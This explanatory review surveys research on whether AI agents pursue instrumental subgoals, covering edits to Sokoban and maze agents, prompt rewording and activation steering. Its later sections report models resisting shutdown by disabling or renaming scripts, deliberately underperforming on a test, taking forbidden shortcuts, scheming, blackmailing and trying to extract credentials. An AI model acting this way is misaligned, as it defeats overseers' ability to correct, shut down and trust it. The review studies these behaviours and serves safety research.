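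Taufeeque and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for both findings. They edited only the square where the box, target or agent was at the time. The activations for all the other squares still described the old plan, so the network held contradictory information and may have malfunctioned. An edit towards a dead end might then fail because nothing else in memory matched it. The "better plan" that appeared afterwards might be largely the old one, which the edit had not removed.

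The 2025 work helps explain how this could happen. The network builds a plan by extending chains of activation forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative activation, which spreads back along a chain and cancels it, so that another route can replace it. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

An edit to one square presumably competes with the chains that reach that square from both ends. If so, contradictory information elsewhere and sensitivity to consequences are partly overlapping explanations, because the network also uses these chains to reject bad plans in ordinary play. Taufeeque and colleagues made this correction fail in one level by forcing the activations near a wall to be positive. This blocked the cancellation, and the network planned a route through the wall.

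### Forcing a detour

A stronger test would edit enough of the plan to make it consistent, then follow the agent to the end of the level. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to this. They trained their own Sokoban agent with the same kind of network and built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by two routes, and in "Box-Shortcut" levels, it could push one of the boxes to a target by two routes.

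The researchers used additive steering with the probe's weights as v and a strength of 1. At every step, they added the vector for "never" at each square on the short route, which pushed the network towards representing that the agent would never step there or push a box from there. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

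The researchers designed 25 levels of each kind and made 200 by reflecting and rotating them. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated everything with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. They used five trained and five random probes and edited each of the three layers separately.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
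|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors produced the detour about 30% of the time in most conditions, so the raw success rates overstate how well the probes had captured the plan. Results also varied widely between random vectors, presumably because some of them disturbed the short route enough to make the agent avoid it. The trained probes still did much better, especially in the third layer.

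When Bush and colleagues then left out the "never" vectors, success rates fell, particularly for the agent's own route. Much of the effect had therefore come from blocking the short route. They also tried editing up to three squares of the long route, but this did not reliably overcome the contradictory information. The extra squares helped when the edit was weak and hurt when it was strong, probably because the activations became too unlike anything the network normally computes.

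These results are more useful than the earlier success rates for judging instrumental behaviour because of how they define success. Taufeeque and colleagues had counted changes to the agent's move, which doesn't show whether the agent went on to solve the level. Here an edit counted as successful when the agent took a worse route and still put every box on a target, so the edit changed the means but not the end. In the examples where the researchers read the plan after the edit, the network had extended the new route well beyond the one square they had marked with a direction.

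The experiment can't show whether the agent would return to the short route once the editing stopped, though, because the "never" edit continued for the whole level.

Another set of levels, called "Cutoff", resembles the corridor with the key. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent has to push this box out of the way first, which is useful only because of the box and target at the far end.

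Without help, the agent solved none of the 200 Cutoff levels. The researchers then edited its plan to represent stepping into the corridor, pushing the nearer box aside, or both. With suitable edits, it could solve levels it had failed. They stopped editing as soon as the box at the entrance moved, and the agent did the rest on its own. This doesn't show that the edited plan persisted in memory, because once the box was out of the way, the agent could have planned the remaining moves from what it saw.

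The results also depended heavily on the layer. In the second layer, marking the agent's step into the corridor was highly successful, but marking the box's move did no better than a random vector. In the third layer, marking the box's move worked much better than marking the agent's step. Someone who tried only one combination of layer and edit could have concluded either that the agent's behaviour was robust to editing or that it was not, depending on the combination.

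### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent could also solve the vast majority of Cutoff levels if the researchers held it still for a few steps at the start. During these "thinking steps", the network receives the same image repeatedly while its recurrent layers continue computing the plan. This changes the internal state without editing it directly.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes gains this time for itself by walking in a circle early in a level. It touches no box and ends up where it started, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles in medium-difficulty levels. In hard levels, the F1 score of the plan read by the box-direction probe rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Walking in circles therefore looks instrumental, with time to plan as the subgoal.

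If so, the agent should stop circling once it no longer needs extra time, just as it should stop fetching a key once the door is open. When the researchers gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also interrupted the agent just as it was about to begin a cycle and gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it would have taken after the cycle for 30 steps or more.

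A retraining experiment supports the same interpretation. The researchers added an action that let the agent stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. Agents trained with this action replaced much of their circling with standing still, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles, including those spent still, stayed roughly constant. Some circling seems to be accidental, since the extra time did not remove all of it. But the result is unusually good evidence that a trained agent pursues something as a means, because much of the circling stopped when the agent had another way to gain time.

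### Redirecting an agent to imaginary cheese

Editing can also change where an agent is trying to go. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to that corner anyway, an example of goal misgeneralisation.

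About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations (32,768 in total). The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active near the cheese. To check whether the 11 channels tracked the cheese's position, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, they measured the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. This action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly, but not only, information about the cheese's position.

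Next they edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in a single channel to 5.5 was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight there. For a shortest path of n steps, where the agent has to take action aᵢ in state sᵢ, the measure is

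P = [π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right actions, so long paths don't score lower merely because they are long. On 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are typical probabilities per step, and the chance of completing a whole path is much lower. An agent that took each right step with probability 0.647 would complete ten in a row about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%. An agent could still reach the target after a wrong turn, so none of these figures is the share of runs that reach it.

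Moving the real cheese to the target square worked even better. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. Redirecting the agent was also harder the farther the target was from its usual path to the top-right corner.

They also tried additive steering. Their "cheese vector" was the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner worked, but subtracting it did not. An experimenter who only adds or only subtracts a vector may therefore miss a real influence.

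In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect on behaviour as hiding the cheese, so the edit resembles a false observation inserted partway through the network. An agent that walks to cheese that isn't there still navigates well, so its instrumental ability has survived. The edit changed the agent's destination, whereas the Sokoban edits changed the route to a fixed destination.

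### When fresh observations overwrite the edit

An agent's return to its original behaviour after an edit is good evidence of robustness only if the edit could have lasted. The maze agent computes each action from the current image alone, so once the editing stops, it does exactly what it would normally do from that square. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a Sokoban network without recurrent memory, which likewise recomputes its plan at every step. A probe could read the plan from this network almost as well, with an F1 score of 84.5. For networks like these, the only open question is whether the agent can cope with the position the edit has left it in, and moving the agent there directly would test that just as well.

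The recurrent Sokoban agent receives an image of the whole board at every layer, so it always has the information to rebuild its plan, but it can't do so all at once. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels involved in planning carried over from one step to the next, so the network had to recompute it from a single observation. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing what the other 37 channels carried over reduced the share by 10.5%, while doing this to a random 37 of the planning channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

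The agent therefore relies heavily on the plan it remembers. After a brief edit to one square, it can still use the current image and the rest of its memory, but it often fails if it loses the whole remembered plan at every step. The agent recovers from small edits, but this doesn't imply that it would recover from larger ones.

Failure to recover also doesn't always mean that an edit did lasting damage. Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned route partway through a level, and the agent formed a new plan in all five examples they show. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in only three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. If so, an edited plan might persist because it works, even though a better one is available.

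A more demanding test would alter information that the current observation doesn't contain. In the corridor, an experimenter could edit the agent's memory so that it registers having the key when it doesn't. Nothing the agent observes on the way to the door would correct the error. At the door, the agent would try to step forward and stay in cell 5. If it then goes back for the key, it has used the failed step to correct its memory, but if it keeps walking into the door, it hasn't recovered from the edit.

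Some newer agents have the kind of memory this test requires. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent agents to survive in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid with predators and scattered patches of food. The agents see only their immediate surroundings, and eating depletes the patches, so they have to remember where other patches are. They begin with exploratory loops and later travel mostly between patches they have found. Exploration earns no reward in itself, so it is a plausible case of instrumental behaviour.

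A decoder could use the network's memory to predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as a strong sign of implicit planning, meaning planning the network learned without being given a procedure for it. But this evidence comes from reading the memory, not editing it, and an agent that travels habitual routes would also be easy to predict.

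Moving a food patch in the agent's memory could distinguish between these explanations. If the agent uses the memory to plan, it should walk to the false location, and it would see nothing to correct the error until it got close. Its behaviour on finding no food would then test whether it can recover, though the situation would be partly familiar because patches also run out in ordinary play.

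## Rewording what language-model agents are told

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as commands in a terminal. Its observations are mostly text, including a system prompt that describes its role and tools, the user's request, and the results the tools return. An experimenter can therefore perturb the agent by editing words, without intervening on its activations directly. But a prompt is harder to perturb than an image, because the prompt also contains the task.

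An experimenter who rewords an agent's prompt has to judge each edit by its meaning rather than its size. Adding the word "not" can reverse the task, while a paraphrase can change every word without changing the task. Noise in the pixels of a video game is easier to control, because it leaves the rewards unchanged and a limit on the change to each pixel keeps the disturbance small.

Suppose the corridor agent got its task in words, as "Open the chest quickly". Someone could reword this in three ways:

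1. "Get the chest open fast" leaves the task unchanged. An agent that now stops fetching the key has failed a test of perturbation robustness.
2. "Open the chest, but give up if it would take more than six steps" clarifies how quick is quick enough. The walk by way of the key takes eight steps, so an agent that stops fetching the key has understood the instruction.
3. "Collect keys" replaces the goal. Fetching the key is now the end itself, so it no longer shows anything about instrumental behaviour.

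The main experiments differ in which of these they do. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep the goal the same while damaging other things that agents read. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) clarified which of two conflicting instructions took priority. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an additional goal.

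### Damaging the inputs but keeping the goal

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks that involve many software applications. The researchers made 12 altered versions of each task. Each version changed one input, either the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the context carried over from earlier interaction, or the tool descriptions. The researchers removed necessary information from that input, added irrelevant information to it, or replaced correct information in it with false information. A separate language model checked that each edit affected only one input and left the goal unchanged and the task still possible.

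When information was missing, an agent could recover by asking for it. One edit removed a figure needed for a calculation about a company takeover. The correct answer stayed the same, but the agent had to ask a simulated user for the figure to work it out. Asking is not rewarded in itself, so these versions are small tests of instrumental behaviour.

All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. A model's normal score predicted its loss poorly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the undamaged APEX-Agents tasks, but Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%.

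The most harmful kind of damage depended on the benchmark. On APEX-Agents, damaging the procedures did the most harm, and irrelevant additions did more harm than missing or false information, although several combinations had similar results. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change. These comparisons cover the five models with full results for every combination.

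Small edits could also do more harm than large ones. In tests with Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. Xu and colleagues point out that a misdescribed tool still runs without errors, so nothing alerts the agent to the problem. Each figure comes from only 19 runs, and the two sets of tasks were different.

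The researchers then read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded at the original task and failed at a damaged version. In 27 of them, the agent's reasoning never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. The most common error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the final answer. Like the SymbolWorld agents given a false instruction, the agent kept working towards the wrong result.

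Some of the 30 failures may be ordinary variation, because the agent attempted each version only once. The test may also be unfair, because an agent that follows a false procedure may be acting reasonably on the information it has, like the corridor agent that goes back for a key it has no record of holding. The drop in scores shows that agents depend on these inputs and seldom check them, but not that they stop pursuing the goal.

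### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The shutdown study began with a finding by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Palisade had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind built a similar environment, working from transcripts that Palisade had released. An episode goes like this:

1. The user tells the agent to keep requesting problems with a particular command until it receives the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers.
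2. With the third problem comes a notice that the next request will shut the agent down.
3. The agent can make the request and lose its chance to submit, or it can do something else.

The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if the agent made the request on its next turn. An agent that looked through some files before making the request counted as non-compliant. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

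| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | When shutdown came | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | During the task | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | During the task | 100% |
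| Nothing about shutdown in advance | After the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes. In the 93% of episodes outside the 7%, the agent most notably tried to submit its answers early, save its work, or read the scripts that controlled the process, so not all of these episodes count as sabotage. The 16% of episodes in which it failed to comply after an advance warning did include attempts to disable or rename the shutdown script. In all of those failures, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress.

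The change in wording that produced full compliance both gave shutdown precedence and told the agent to keep requesting problems. The researchers added the second instruction because the agent sometimes stopped calling tools, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict definition counted that as a failure. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling an agent that was already willing to shut down how to do it.

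OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, across 500 episodes. No failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and none in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. The researchers accept that resistance might reappear with more samples or in a modified environment.

The condition with shutdown after the task is the best evidence on whether the agent treated staying on as a means or an end, because it included no statement of priorities. The agent stopped resisting once it had submitted its answers and staying on no longer helped with the task. This meets the criterion that pursuit should stop once the subgoal is useless. An agent that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before. The threat of being wiped is weaker evidence, because the researchers combined it with the instruction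 to put shutdown first. Without that instruction, the threat might have made a difference.

Other attempts at clarification have had mixed results. In a one-week replication published by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's wording and in none of 100 under wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. But Palisade's own clarifications worked less well, even when Google DeepMind tried them in its environment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews Palisade's later results for 13 models. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

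### Misunderstood or outweighed

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, but they thought that behaviour this sensitive to wording gave little evidence of one.

In the comments, a critic argued that this missed the interesting part of the result. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will resist shutdown in order to finish a task. An agent may recognise that staying on would help and still comply, because it gives more weight to explicit instructions. The clarified prompt would then have outweighed the agent's reason to resist, even if the agent had never misunderstood anything. The critic also doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful means an agent might find, and expected instrumental reasoning to grow stronger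 as developers trained agents on longer tasks.

In reply, one of the study's authors distinguished between narrow and general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, an agent resists shutdown because it sees that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. In the general kind, training has left the agent with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. The author thought that narrow convergence and instruction-following could explain everything observed, so the experiment gave no reason to believe in the general kind.

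The critic did not accept that the distinction mattered much for risk. If an agent works out afresh in every session that staying on is useful, it is about as dangerous as an agent with a permanent drive to stay on, since the reasoning applies to nearly any goal. The author thought the distinction was crucial, because if an agent's goals come from its prompt, a developer can also put limits in the prompt and say that they take precedence. Such an agent would be a powerful tool, whereas one with goals of its own would be dangerous in its own right.

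Both sides accept that resistance served the task, so it was instrumental behaviour. The study is evidence against self-preservation as an end, but it does not refute the critic's point about instrumental convergence. The new wording changed what the agent was supposed to do, so the jump to 100% is not a failure of perturbation robustness. Thorstad also finds the original resistance unsurprising in models that had been told to complete a task. He adds that Palisade's experiment involved no serious harm, so it gives little support to the claim that agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

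Another reader doubted that the instructions had been ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz, told in advance to let anyone who asks take their pen, would not hide it. An author replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game may well assume the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning and 89% of those with one. These figures suggest that the agent often misread the situation, but without the same figures for compliant episodes, it is hard to tell how much this contributed to the resistance.

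### Tests that would separate the explanations

Both sides expect the agent to comply if it is ordered to accept shutdown, so giving that order cannot settle the dispute. The critic proposed adding only a general statement that the agent's real goal is to obey the user's intent, and predicted that the agent would keep resisting. This test cannot settle the dispute either, because the author also expected resistance, but on the grounds that an agent in such a strange situation doesn't know what the user intends.

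A better test would clarify what the user wants without giving an order. The researchers could tell the agent that the user knows any unsubmitted answers will be lost and doesn't mind. If the agent had resisted because it thought the user needed the answers, it should stop resisting. An agent that had taken on the maths task as its own goal would still have a reason to resist.

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh ran a similar experiment on another behaviour, DeepSeek R1's deliberate underperformance on an arithmetic test. A sentence in R1's prompt suggested that the user wanted to deploy it, and a document said that a score above 50% would prevent deployment and lead to the removal of its arithmetic knowledge. The researchers deleted the sentence and moved the rule into a changelog, with a note that it still applied. R1 then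 scored 50% or less in 4.2% of runs, down from 60.5%, although nobody had ordered it to do well. This points to a misunderstanding, though R1 may also have paid less attention to a rule in a changelog.

The opposite approach is to make the rule clear and vary how useful it would be to break it. If an agent misbehaves only because it has misunderstood the rule, usefulness should make little difference once the rule is clear. If instructions merely outweigh the reasons for misbehaving, some agents should break the rule when doing so is useful enough. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) took this approach with ten models and seven office-like tasks. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as disabling shutdown controls or moving another team's credits without approval. The table shows how often agents took the shortcut in 210 runs per condition.

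| Status of the shortcut | What else was different | Shortcut taken |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Nothing | 1.9% |
| Vaguely worded rule | Nothing | 6.7% |
| Forbidden | Success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Forbidden | Success described as critical, in existential terms | 1.4% |
| Forbidden | Official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted | Nothing | 8.1% |
| Permitted | Shortcut useless for the task | 0.5% |

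Vague rules increased misbehaviour, but blocking the official route increased it much more, even though the shortcut was still forbidden. In most cases where an agent took a shortcut, it had tried the official route first and had opened a document containing the relevant rule. This fits the critic's view that instructions compete with usefulness. More dramatic wording made no difference, but agents almost never took a permitted shortcut when it was made useless, so they seem to have responded to what would help with the task.

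Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, so the competition is clear in only some of the models. In a follow-up on three tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, and in 4 of 18 when the researchers added a stronger reminder to report obstacles and keep to the rules.

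None of these experiments tests a goal the agent acquired in training. A reader of the shutdown study suggested replacing the maths instructions with a goal instilled by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so that there would be no conflicting instructions to misunderstand. One of the study's authors expected stronger resistance in that case.

An experimenter could test for self-preservation as an end by threatening to replace the agent when no task depends on its survival. Another reader thought Anthropic's blackmail experiments had already come close to this. Models in a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair, even when the experimenters had given them no specific goal. Anthropic suspected that the threats came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning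 about the company's interests and the models' suspicion of the setup, so these experiments do not isolate the motive either.

### Giving the agent a long-term goal

*SchemeArena* contains 400 scenarios for studying scheming, which Ruan and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Each scenario gives an agent a role, some files and tools, and a harmless short-term task that it can complete honestly. The researchers can then add elements to the prompt, such as a long-term goal or pressure. In one example, an agent auditing a bank's security has the long-term goal of gaining lasting access to the bank's systems and making the bank depend on the agent, so that the agent stays in use. Pressure might be a statement that the agent's contract will end immediately if it finds no serious security problems.

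With neither pressure nor a long-term goal, models schemed in 21.7% to 31.9% of runs. Pressure alone added 2.0 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rate to 74.4% for OpenAI's o1, 75.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 79.1% for Qwen3-32B and 81.2% for Qwen3-8B. Adding pressure to the goal made little further difference.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that these rates do not estimate how often agents scheme in ordinary use. They first ran each candidate scenario with a long-term goal and a hint that encouraged the agent to pursue it, and kept the scenario only if at least one model schemed. This selection probably exaggerates both the overall rates and the effect of the goal, because it removed the scenarios in which no model schemed even with the goal and hint.

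The scoring is also uncertain. A language model classified runs as scheming or not, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones. They report 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall, which is possible only if the model labelled every run in the comparison as scheming. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model correctly labels runs without scheming, which matters most for the scheming rate measured with neither element added.

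Even with perfect scoring, adding a long-term goal would be closer to changing the reward function than to adding noise to an observation, because the instructions for generating scenarios asked for a long-term goal that conflicted with the short-term task. Ruan and colleagues call these goals instrumental, but the prompt gives them to the agent as ends. An agent that has been told to secure its continued deployment doesn't need to work out that survival is useful, and may just be following the prompt.

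Pressure is closer to a test of instrumental behaviour because it leaves the task unchanged and gives the agent a reason to care about its own survival without telling it to. The increase of 2.0 to 8.5 points is modest for scenarios selected because they can produce scheming.

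## Steering the activations of language models

Rewording a prompt may change the task as well as the agent's internal state. Steering the activations, as researchers did with the Sokoban and maze agents, changes the internal state while keeping the prompt the same.

### The internal state of a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the network holds a list of activations, and every layer adds its results to that list. The layers also use attention, which gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from those with high weights. To avoid repeating work, the network normally stores what attention needs from earlier tokens. Its internal state therefore consists of the activations at each layer and token and this stored context.

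Steering a model at one token can affect later tokens even after the steering stops, because the model stores context. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026, *What Drives Representation Steering?*) studied steering that changes whether models refuse requests. They found that this steering mainly alters the information that attention copies and has little effect on the attention weights. When they froze those weights, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families.

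The model also reads the text it has already written. If steering makes it write something irrelevant, those words stay in its context and may cause further errors. But they are also evidence of the mistake that the model could use to recover, much as the image of the board gave the Sokoban agent the information to rebuild its plan.

### Finding a direction

Researchers usually find a steering direction by subtracting one set of activations from another, the same method that produced the maze agent's cheese vector. For a language model, the two sets might come from pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, except that in one prompt of each pair the agent realises it is being tested. Researchers then average the differences over all the pairs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated version for character traits such as sycophancy. To check a vector, the researchers add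 it to the activations and see whether the model shows more of the trait.

A direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into a large number of features, each with its own direction. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. A third method uses gradients to compute which change in the activations would most favour one answer over another.

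None of these methods is fully reliable, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled which is best. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that vectors from contrasting examples tend to work better when the two sets of activations are clearly separated. As with the Sokoban edits, steering may therefore fail because the direction was poorly chosen.

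### Pushing Llama off topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models can recover while the push continues. Each trial went like this:

1. The researchers asked one of 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet.
2. They chose a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question and added its direction to one layer at every token of the answer.
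3. A second language model split the answer wherever the first had explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

The steering strength was set separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 on the first attempt. In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards body positions while answering a question about how to calculate probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

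Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In 3.8% of all responses, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first, so about half of the restarts helped. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether this difference comes from size, architecture or training. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B at a layer chosen because it gave clearer results, which may have favoured that model.

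This experiment measures whether the model persists in a task, not whether it pursues an instrumental subgoal, because the model returns to the explanation the user asked for. A similar test for the corridor agent would be to keep pushing it back after it had passed the door, when it only had to walk to the chest, and an agent that never fetches keys could still do well on that test.

Steering seems to cause the restarts, because the models never restarted in 7,892 trials without it. The restarts do not depend on the sparse autoencoder. When the steering directions were taken from Wikipedia articles instead, the recovery rate was 3.6%, though this comes from only 278 responses.

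However, the model does not need to detect the interference with its activations to restart. Reading its own irrelevant text is apparently enough. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginnings of off-topic answers, as if the copy had written them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Under steering, which apparently makes restarting harder, the model restarted on the same questions in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded. The steered rates are below the overall 7.4% because the comparison left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early.

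It is less clear how the model stays on topic afterwards. In 447 cases of recovery, the text after the restart had an average relevance score of 54.5. When McKenzie and colleagues instead gave the steered model an equally long passage of relevant text to continue, the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without the passage. Recent relevant text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the wording of the correction may account for some of the rest, or that the act of correcting may engage other mechanisms in the network. Selection may also exaggerate the gap, because a case counted as a recovery only if its later text was better, while the continuations were not selected this way.

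To look for these mechanisms, the researchers compared the model's activations on correctly paired questions and answers with its activations on shuffled pairs, and found 26 features that differed. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity instead gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, which was within the margin of error of the normal 3.8%.

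The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts happen without them. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones. In a further check on 20 new questions, recovery fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only three responses in samples of about 240.

Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. *Steering Awareness* (2025) found a similar gap between noticing steering and resisting it. The paper trained models to report when they were being steered, and the best detected up to 95.5% of concepts that had not appeared in training. Yet on a test of factual questions, the trained models were easier to steer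 than before the training.

### Answers about shutdown

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, steered a much smaller model on a question closer to instrumental behaviour. Each prompt briefly described a shutdown and offered two answers, labelled A and B, one accepting the shutdown (STOP) and the other leaving the process running (KEEP). Davaripour presented each scenario with the answers in both orders and measured which label had the higher probability of being the model's next token.

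Davaripour used gradients to compute how the activations at layer 10 would have to change to favour KEEP over STOP in each of 24 training scenarios, and averaged the results to get a steering direction. Pushing the activations the opposite way should favour STOP. A classifier first decided whether a scenario was about shutdown. If it was, and the model preferred KEEP, the procedure tried pushes of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the length of the activation vector. It accepted the smallest push that changed the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from A and B.

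The procedure rarely worked, changing the model's answer in two of 84 eligible presentations of scenarios held back for the final test, with pushes of 10% and 20%. The number of shutdown answers that favoured STOP rose from 76 to 78 out of 192. In both cases the model already chose STOP when the answers were in the other order, so the push removed an inconsistency rather than overcoming a stable preference for staying on. Both cases concerned the model's own shutdown, and the procedure changed none of the 51 eligible answers about shutting down another process.

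No decision changed in 192 presentations of unrelated tasks. But the classifier mistook only 8 of the 96 unrelated scenarios for shutdown scenarios, so the procedure would not have steered most of them. The result shows that the whole procedure is selective, but it is much weaker evidence of how the steering itself would affect other answers. Davaripour also acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison in which another direction gets the same number of attempts. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the small effect came from the chosen direction and how much from trying up to five strengths.

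The 82 unchanged answers are not good evidence of robust self-preservation either, because the procedure tried only one direction at one layer and rejected any push that changed the probabilities too much. More fundamentally, staying on did not help the model complete any task, so a preference for KEEP would not have been instrumental. In Google DeepMind's shutdown study, by contrast, shutdown could stop the agent from submitting its maths answers.

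Answers like these can show that a direction affects how a model responds to descriptions of shutdown, but not that the model would spot a shutdown notice while working, find a way around it and carry that out. A model might choose STOP when asked and still rename a shutdown script to finish a job. To find out whether the answers predict actions, an experimenter would have to apply the same steering to an agent with real tools and an unfinished task.

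### Steering agents that break rules

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments on actions. Early versions of this model sometimes took destructive or unauthorised steps to complete a user's task. In one session, a user asked the agent to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The agent reported that it lacked the credentials to sign it, but the user insisted that it had done so before. The agent then searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. This search was instrumental because the agent needed the credentials only to sign the change.

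The researchers replayed this session while steering along a feature they had labelled "unsafe and risky code". Subtracting the feature reduced the search for credentials, and the agent worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, but the agent more often refused to go on because it judged the task unsafe. Since credential searches fall in both cases, an experimenter also needs to record whether the agent continues the task by other means or abandons it.

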